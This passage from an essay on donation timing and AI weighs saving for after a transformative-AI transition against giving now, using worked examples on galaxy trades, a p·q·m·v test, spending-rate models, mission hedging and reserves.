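This rises quickly, then levels off just below 100. The altruist's benefit equals the number of galaxies they have. The land would give the owner 2 units of benefit, but the altruist has no use for it.

The owner's benefit is 99 with 99 galaxies and 98 with 49, so giving up 50 galaxies reduces that benefit by only 1 unit, while the land is worth 2.

| | Owner's benefit | Altruist's benefit |
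|---|---|---|
| No trade | 99 | 1 |
| Altruist swaps the land for 50 galaxies | 100 | 51 |
| The law forbids any transfer | 99 | 1 |

The owner would trade as many as 66 galaxies for the land and still be slightly better off. If the owner's benefit had also risen by 1 unit for every galaxy, the owner would have traded no more than two.

The example also shows why the altruist needs to offer something in return. The owner has little use for the last fifty galaxies but would still rather keep them than give them away for nothing. After the transition, altruists might offer land on Earth, early access to something scarce, or help with a project the owner cares about.

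If a legislature decides who gets each galaxy and forbids transfers, the whole gain disappears, even if the division is fair. Suppose the legislature gives the altruist and the owner 50 galaxies each. The altruist is much better off than under the original division, but the owner would still have given up another 25 galaxies for the land. A majority could do more damage by banning activities that it cares little about but a minority values highly.

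Politics can also create gains that private trade would miss. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses causes that many people value but few would pay for alone. Suppose 1,000 people each get 1 unit of benefit from spending a dollar on themselves, while a dollar spent on protecting wildlife gives each of them 0.01 units. Nobody has a selfish reason to pay for the wildlife. But if a tax takes a dollar from everyone and spends it on wildlife, each person loses 1 unit and gains 10. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely, but not dividing it among so many independent authorities that they cannot coordinate. In the galaxy example, the ban on transfers destroyed the gain, and a government could tax people without banning transfers.

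#### Bargaining before anyone has won

Altruists might get better terms by bargaining before anyone knows who will own what. Suppose the owner and the altruist are still competing, and each has an even chance of winning all 100 galaxies. By the same formula, winning is worth about 99 to the owner, so an even chance of winning is worth about 49.5, while one guaranteed galaxy is worth 50. The owner would therefore rather take one galaxy for certain, which would leave the altruist with 99 instead of an even chance of 100.

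Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) similarly argues that groups with different values may do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. This opportunity ends once someone has won, because an owner who already has 100 galaxies doesn't need to insure against getting none. The altruist would then have to offer land again. Forethought also argues that timing matters, because many people today would be content with goods that satisfy them quickly, but once they are very rich they may want only more of whatever they never tire of.

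### Rival bidders and threats

Altruists would have to bid for galaxies against everyone else whose desires never level off, including people who wanted them for copies of themselves or for monuments. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with such desires as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred were an altruist, altruists would make up about a tenth of the bidders. If all the bidders were equally rich and competed for the fifty spare galaxies in the earlier example, altruists would end up with about five.

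These rivals would gain little from trading with each other, since each could use every galaxy and would want a lot in return for giving any up. Agreeing on most things might not help. Two people who both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Rivals could gain more if the same resources could serve both sets of values. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom could together create a society whose members were both happy and wise.

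Threats could do more harm than competition. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob pays her. Suppose Bob has created 51 galaxies' worth of good, and Alice could use one galaxy to cause suffering that Bob considers as bad as 100 galaxies' worth of good. Carrying out the threat would take Bob's total from 51 to minus 49. He might pay almost anything to prevent that, and Alice could threaten him again after he paid.

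Forethought says that it has not studied threats in depth and that researchers have published little about them because spreading their work could make threats more common. People who take morality seriously may be less willing to threaten others, which would put them at a disadvantage. A legal system that reliably prevented extortion would solve much of the problem, but it is not obvious that everyone would agree to one or that it would last.

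Even peaceful trade requires trading partners and reliable contracts. Advanced AI might help by making unbreakable promises possible. But if one ruler controlled everything, an altruist could trade only if that ruler wanted something the altruist could supply.

### A tiny share of space

If people divided space in proportion to wealth, an ordinary saver with $1 million could receive about 16 galaxies. That saver owns two-billionths of the world's wealth, if the total is about $500 trillion, and MacAskill cites an estimate that people could reach about eight billion galaxies beyond the Milky Way. If dilution during the transition cut the saver's wealth share by 99.9%, the portion would be 1.6% of one galaxy, or about 1.6 billion stars in a galaxy the size of the Milky Way.

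This is far more than anyone could use for personal comfort. An altruist who used it to create flourishing societies could do more good than all philanthropists to date. But it would be only two-trillionths of the total, so what the other owners did with their galaxies would matter enormously more.

Space might be divided up surprisingly soon. Forethought estimates that sending small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy would probably use only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking it, its first owners could keep it for as long as they liked or trade it away.

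Nobody knows whether wealth would determine who owns resources in space, and countries have not yet agreed who may own them. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A first-come, first-served rule would favour whoever launched first, so a donor with shares in a rocket company might do well while one with an equally valuable farm got nothing. If governments gave an equal share to each of the roughly eight billion people alive today, everyone would get about one galaxy regardless of their savings. *On owning galaxies* attributes the belief that OpenAI shares will soon buy galaxies to a lack of imagination about how different the future could be.

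#### Permanent moon ownership

By early 2026, some people in Silicon Valley feared that they had only a few years left to get rich before AI ended social mobility and trapped them in a "permanent underclass". Scott Alexander made fun of this fear in the Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks AI will most likely lead either to everyone's death or to plenty for all, with only a narrow range of outcomes in which a few oligarchs own everything. Even then, he argues, his readers would be fine, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and at worst each reader would own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

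Alexander would rather his readers spent these years doing something worth remembering, because future historians might study this generation as closely as people now study classical Athens. His example is St Veronica, whom Christians still honour for handing Jesus a cloth, while everyone has forgotten the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. His suggestions include making art, discovering something and donating to a cause.

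Alexander has a good argument against saving money just to be richer than other people. It is much weaker against saving in order to give, because a donor with more wealth than they need could give it away, as Alexander hopes Amodei will. Alexander's reassurance also depends on the oligarchs keeping their promises when nobody can force them to. Without that generosity, people who had no property and could not find work might get no share of the wealth.

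The July 2026 essay *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to treating as tolerable a scenario in which some people buy up others' galaxies and leave behind a permanent underclass that is rich by today's standards. The wealthy end up in control because people can exchange their claims in space for assets on Earth, and the essay points out that whoever designs the claims could prohibit this. A ban on sales would stop a family from trading its galaxy for a nicer house, but it would also stop an altruist from buying galaxies that their owners had no use for.

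## When does saving for after the transition beat giving before it?

A rough test can help a donor who is deciding between saving and giving. Count the good that a dollar does today as one unit. Saving the dollar until after the transition does more good on average if

p·q·m·v > 1

Here p is the chance that the world avoids catastrophe, q is the chance that someone then honours the donor's claim, m is the factor by which the fund grows, and v is how much good a unit of the fund does after the transition, relative to a unit given now.

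Suppose p is 0.7 and q is 0.5, both invented numbers. The donor then has a 35% chance of having anything to spend. In the earlier example of a fund that earned 20% a year for ten years while world wealth grew 30% a year, the fund's purchasing power rose 7.4-fold. With m = 7.4, the first three factors multiply to about 2.6, so saving is better if v is above about 0.39. If m instead measures the fund's share of world wealth, which fell to 37% of what it had been, the product is about 0.13 and v has to be above about 7.7.

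Both calculations describe the same fund in the same future, but they give opposite answers because the donors have different reasons for thinking that v is close to 1. If a donor sends cash to poor people, a dollar keeps its value as long as such people still exist, so saving does 2.6 times as much good as giving now. For a donor who bids against other rich people for land, a given share of world wealth keeps its value, so saving does only 13% as much good as giving now. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 20 because world wealth grew 20-fold, which means 1% of it buys 20 times as much after the transition.

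A saver's most important competitors may be other donors. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* describes a donor who could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, other donors' AI shares will have grown too, and the $10 billion will be only 1% of a trillion-dollar annual total. Measured by share of philanthropic funding, m is therefore 0.02 (1% / 50%). This measure is too pessimistic for most purposes, because it implies that doubling every donor's money would achieve nothing, but it fits causes with only a few good projects to fund.

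### Why the four numbers depend on each other

A donor who estimates p, q, m and v separately and multiplies the averages can get the wrong answer. Suppose the world survives, the claim is honoured, and a boom and ordinary growth are then equally likely. In the boom, the fund grows enormously, but governments have ended most poverty, so the money can do little good.

| | Boom | Ordinary growth | Average |
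|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the fund (m) | 14 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| Value of a unit afterwards (v) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| m·v | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The average of m·v is 1.1, and the 35% chance of having anything to spend reduces this to less than 0.4, so saving does much worse than giving before the transition. Multiplying the average m by the average v instead gives about 4.1, or 1.4 after the same reduction, which wrongly favors saving because it ignores that the fund is largest when it is least useful.

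The correlation could also favour saving. In a February 2025 comment on *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, Maresca worried that AI could leave billions of people without work or significant savings just as returns to capital rose. If v were 1 in the boom and 0.1 otherwise, saving would do about 2.5 times as much good as giving now.

Claims are also less secure when they are worth more. Sanders's bill, for example, is more likely to pass if AI companies come to dominate the economy. A donor who multiplies an enormous m by today's q is therefore probably too optimistic.

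MacAskill's views on the future make v larger. According to a commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, he thinks the futures humanity might survive into differ so much in value that aiming for the best of them matters more than preventing extinction. Saving makes more sense on this view, since it may be easier to see how to influence the future once the transition is under way. Another commenter there quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible.

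#### Giving can change the odds

The test treats p and q as fixed, but money given now can raise both. A grant for AI safety research might make catastrophe less likely, and a grant to defend courts might make it more likely that governments honour claims afterwards. The LessWrong page *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* expresses tentative 2026 estimates of this effect as equally valuable reductions in the chance of an AI takeover.

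| When the donor spends | What the money buys | Value of $1 billion in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intelligence explosion | Work by AI safety nonprofits | 0.15 percentage points |
| During it | Computing power, mainly for AI safety work | 0.04 points, perhaps 0.1 with better investing |
| After it | Control over resources in space | 0.05 points |

The estimate for giving after the transition assumes that the fund's share of world wealth grows 150-fold. If the share instead fell to 37% of its starting value, as in the worked example, the money would do about 400 times less good. The main reason given on the page for expecting such growth is that AI companies might go from 4% of world wealth to 60%, which would multiply an average AI investor's share by 15. The remaining tenfold increase would come from borrowing to invest and choosing better companies. Commenters replied that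 borrowing could wipe out a fund if events went slightly differently, and that some of the 60% would belong to new companies that outsiders could not invest in early.

Even if the first row is right, AI safety donors as a group could not put all their money there. By the page's estimates, more than $100 billion in today's money will become available for AI safety, but nonprofits could use only about $7 billion before superintelligence arrives. The $7 billion figure is based on nonprofit spending that starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows 1.6-fold annually, while donors' investments double every year. If investments grow more slowly, funding the same nonprofits will take far more of the available money.

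### Planning only for the futures where money matters

Savers sometimes think they should plan only for futures in which money still matters, because their savings make no difference in the others. This reasoning is sound for someone who has already decided to save and is choosing what to buy. If an AI takeover would make farmland and an index fund equally worthless, the risk of one is no reason to prefer either investment.

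The advice to ignore futures in which money stops mattering misleads a donor who could give now instead, because a gift made now does good whatever happens to money later. Suppose a dollar given now does 1 unit of good, and a saved dollar does 2 units if money still matters and none if it doesn't. If the chance that money still matters is 35%, the saved dollar does 0.7 units on average, so giving now is better. Ignoring the bad futures has the same effect as setting p and q to 1, and would make saving look twice as good as giving.

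It can also mislead a saver choosing between assets that become usable at different times. A one-year bond and a locked-up stake in a private company might both be worthless after an AI takeover in three years, but the bondholder would have had two years to spend the money after the bond matured.

Even if a donor plans only for a late transition because a fund needs time to grow, some of the spending that pays off in that case has to start early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a strong AI safety community in China, which would be more valuable if transformative AI were further away, partly because building one would probably take a long time. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if transformative AI arrives soon.

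### How fast to spend on AI safety

A donor can also spend part of the fund each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety. Each year the funder buys some research and some influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The funder's aim is to maximise

U = ∫ f(t)·Q(t)·e^(−dt) dt

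Here f(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, covers other disasters that would make the work useless. Q follows an S-shaped curve, so a little research and influence barely improves the odds, a moderate amount improves them quickly, and more beyond that adds little.

Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 inputs. Its funder starts with $4 billion, which grows 20% a year at first and eventually 8.5%. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more new research, so spending everything at once would be wasteful. Influence halves in 2.8 years unless the funder keeps paying for it, and it becomes more expensive as other groups compete for developers' attention. Cook and Corlouer estimate that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually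 buy 2% as much as in 2015.

They found these best average spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a percentage of the fund each year:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

At the time, the AI safety community was spending at most 3% a year. Timelines matter most when the problem is hard. A funder who expects AGI soon has to spend at once, while one who expects it decades from now can let the money grow until there is enough to reach the steep part of the curve. A higher discount rate also favours spending faster, and slower growth of the fund favours spending more slowly.

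Following the best spending schedule sometimes helps only a little. Compared with spending 4% a year, it increases the discounted chance of success by 39% if AGI is likely around 2030 and the problem is of medium difficulty. If the problem is hard, the increase is 12% when AGI is likely around 2030, the case with the highest recommended spending rate, and less than 2% when AGI is likely around 2050.

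These inputs are mostly guesses. Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, "sometimes no more". *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* counted $32.3 billion across the effective altruism community, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks after the paper was published. Readers objected in the comments that 2% a year was far too high a discount rate for disasters other than AI, and that it was very counterintuitive for spending to peak after the most likely date for AGI.

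The main limitation for savers is that Cook and Corlouer's model places no value on money left over after AGI arrives, so its results cannot support saving for afterwards, however good the opportunities might be. The model is more useful as a warning about m. Giving the funder ten times as much money at the start only roughly doubled the discounted chance of success. A tenfold increase in funding probably would not let a whole field do ten times as much good, though it may for a small donor.

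#### A simpler rule

*Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* (2026) presents a simpler model that also assumes money is worthless after the "singularity". Its author wants to give equal amounts each year until then, as a compromise between the compounding benefits of early gifts and the better information behind late ones. That would mean giving 20% of the starting fund each year if the singularity were certain to come in five years, or 10% if it were certain to come in ten. A donor who thinks the two dates equally likely applies each rule to half the money, giving 15% a year for five years and then, if the singularity has not yet happened, 5% a year for the next five.

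For a full range of dates, the fraction to give in year T is

∫ f(t)/t dt, for all t from T onwards

With a median of seven years, the author calculates that a donor should give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. The model leaves out investment returns, which a commenter considered a serious omission because funds that bet on AI might earn 50% to 100% a year. The author replied that a few excellent years are weak evidence of high future returns, and that shares which do very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. The omission makes little difference at a 5% return, but at 100% a dollar becomes four in two years, and the case for giving 20% immediately is much weaker.

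### What the largest funders are doing

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is increasing its AI giving quickly. It directs money mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving also says that Good Ventures' assets grew by roughly 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025, so AI spending has grown much faster than the fund did over those two years.

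The organisation is moving quickly mainly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years and because it expects many new donors. Recipients need time to hire and plan, so it considers money they receive today worth more than money they receive in two years.

Coefficient Giving is also spending faster on global health. It raised its 2026 commitment to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). These include vaccination and malaria prevention. The main reason was again the expected growth in other funding. A secondary reason was that transformative AI, if it goes safely, could make the world so rich that it needs less of this kind of giving.

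Coefficient Giving expects v to fall for global health. It has already halved the good it requires from each dollar, and will now pay up to $100 to save a year of healthy life, which implies a previous limit of about $50. If new donors pushed the price to $200, a fund would have to double after inflation to do as much good as it can today, even with no risk of losing the money.

New donors could bring very large sums. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and donors from Anthropic have perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic assets, and finds a spending rate of 10% a year plausible. CGD's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) expects the AI boom to bring $50 billion to $100 billion of philanthropic spending a year. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), the blogger jefftk, a smaller donor, considered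 dipping into savings to give sooner because of the expected new money.

This reasoning depends on AI companies keeping their value. Coefficient Giving says it is quite possible that the expected money will not arrive. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* points out that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, which it calls the largest organisations in effective altruism, are now exposed to the same volatile source of wealth. If AI shares crashed, charities that had expanded to absorb the new money would be short of it. Savings in short-term bonds would then be unusually valuable, so some donors have a reason to hold assets that have little to do with AI.

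Good Ventures has also long preferred to spend quickly, so its decisions only partly reflect its judgment about AI. A foundation that wanted to last for centuries could accept the same forecasts and spend more slowly.

### Mission hedging

Mission hedging means holding investments that pay most in the scenarios where the donor's money is most needed. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019), the economist Roth Tran first formally modeled how a foundation should invest in companies whose activities it opposes. Foundations usually sell such shares or ignore the conflict. Roth Tran found that buying extra shares can help if the company earns more when it does more of what the foundation is fighting, because the foundation then has more money when it has more to do. For example, a climate charity that owned oil shares would be richer if the world burned more oil.

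Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that $1 invested in an index fund becomes $2 either way. The same dollar invested in AI shares becomes $3.50 with fast progress and $0.50 with slow progress. Both investments are worth $2 on average. For the last two columns of the table, suppose also that a dollar does 3 units of good in one case and 1 in the other.

| | Value, fast AI | Value, slow AI | Average good if money matters more with fast AI | Average good if money matters more with slow AI |
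|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | $2 | $2 | 4 | 4 |
| AI shares | $3.50 | $0.50 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

AI shares do almost 40% more good if the donor needs money most when AI moves quickly, and almost 40% less if the donor needs it most when AI moves slowly. A donor who wants to fund emergency safety research might expect the first case. But the LessWrong estimates assume that money is less valuable in worlds where Anthropic succeeds, because other donors will be richer and fewer good opportunities will remain. They also put AI safety donors' eventual share of Anthropic at about 7%, already a massive overexposure, and come with advice that shareholders sell most of their stock as soon as they can. An outside donor who buys AI shares adds to the field's existing exposure.

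Even donors who need money most in a fast transition may struggle to find a good hedge. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* estimates that a simple AI portfolio would have a correlation of 0.3 at best with AI progress, so progress would explain less than a tenth of the variation in its returns. Under most assumptions tested, a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money did better. This fits Andrews and Farboodi's finding that Nvidia's share price mostly didn't move unusually around AI releases.

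Owning AI shares can also create a conflict of interest. If a foundation paid for a campaign to pause AI development and the campaign succeeded, the foundation's AI shares would probably fall, so its trustees might start to favour milder campaigns. Governments are also most likely to tax or take over AI companies after fast progress, when the hedge is supposed to pay off.

Mission hedging also commits the donor to one cause. A commenter on *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* argues that because the donor gives up flexibility, they need to be confident that the cause will stay important. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that mission hedging was "a specific strategy for specific foundations", and was not arguing against selling objectionable shares in general.

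A donor can mission hedge by putting only part of a portfolio into AI. In an example from *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*, an ordinary investor has 10% of a portfolio in an oil company and a mission hedger has 19%. A donor with an index fund already owns a lot of AI stock, so a modest hedge might mean buying only a little more.

### Keeping a reserve for the transition itself

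Donors can also save money to spend during the transition, before its outcome is settled. In a podcast episode from Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson argue that donors should spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving AI. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then. Charities could also expand by using AI workers instead of spending years hiring people, and donors who adapt faster than large institutions might find "crazy philanthropic bargains".

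In a draft that Manifund saw, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's own figure is 30% to 50%.

A reserve avoids some of the risks in the original test. If the donor spends it before a catastrophe can happen, it does not have to survive one, so p drops out. Suppose the donor plans to spend the reserve after five years, halfway through the ten-year example, and has an 80% chance of still being able to use it then. The table shows how much good a unit has to do at each date to match a unit given now.

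| | Chance the money is usable | v needed, by purchasing power | v needed, by wealth share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give now | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Spend after five years | 80% | 0.46 | 2.1 |
| Spend after ten years | 35% | 0.39 | 7.7 |

A donor who cares about purchasing power needs about the same v during the transition as after it, so the choice between those dates depends on which offers better uses for the money. A donor who competes with other wealthy people would need money to be twice as effective during the transition as before it, and almost eight times as effective afterwards. For that donor, a reserve to spend during the transition is much easier to justify than a fund to spend after it.

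Cook and Corlouer tested a similar idea by supposing that the funder learns from a "fire alarm" exactly when AGI will arrive. A real donor would have to judge this without an alarm. With six months' warning and the ability to spend 10% of the remaining money, the discounted chance of success was 36% higher than with no alarm. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it was 56% higher. The alarm also raised the optimal rate of spending before it went off, so even a funder who expects a warning should not hoard money for it.

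Some giving has to start before there is a clear warning. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that organisations need years to earn the trust of policymakers and AI companies, and that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. The commenter Denkenberger mentions growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories, which both have long lead times. Manifund adds that donors need practice at giving away large sums, and that people may already have lost influence by the time AI can run a foundation for them.

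MacAskill accepts part of this. He thinks the best spending now may be whatever lets donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He also worries that his whole argument could fail if charities can learn to operate at scale only through slow, real-world experience. Grants to build organisations and a reserve to expand them can therefore complement each other, because the reserve will be worth much less if nobody has built organisations that can use a sudden $100 million.

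Computing power is the most obvious thing to buy with a reserve, since in principle an AI system can start work as soon as someone pays for it. But the LessWrong estimates come with a warning that donors may not be able to turn money into computing power, or use it well. Chips are already scarce, and during an intelligence explosion their owners might prefer to keep them for their own use. A donor could reduce this risk by signing a contract in advance, though the supplier might still profit from breaking it.

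The reserve also has to be in assets the donor can sell quickly, and the people in charge need permission to act fast. Coefficient Giving recently approved a $10 million grant 12 days after first talking with the recipient. It had changed its rules so that a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Someone with $10,000 can give it all to the best project available today without making the next dollar noticeably less useful, but someone giving away $10 billion now would run out of excellent projects and have to fund worse ones.

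Anyone who waits may also stop wanting to give. MacAskill and Davidson discuss irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation whose constitution limits its spending. This would protect the fund from the donor's later selfishness, but the donor would have to write the rules before knowing what the transition looked like. Narrow rules might forbid the most useful grant, while broad rules would leave the decision to trustees whose values could change too.
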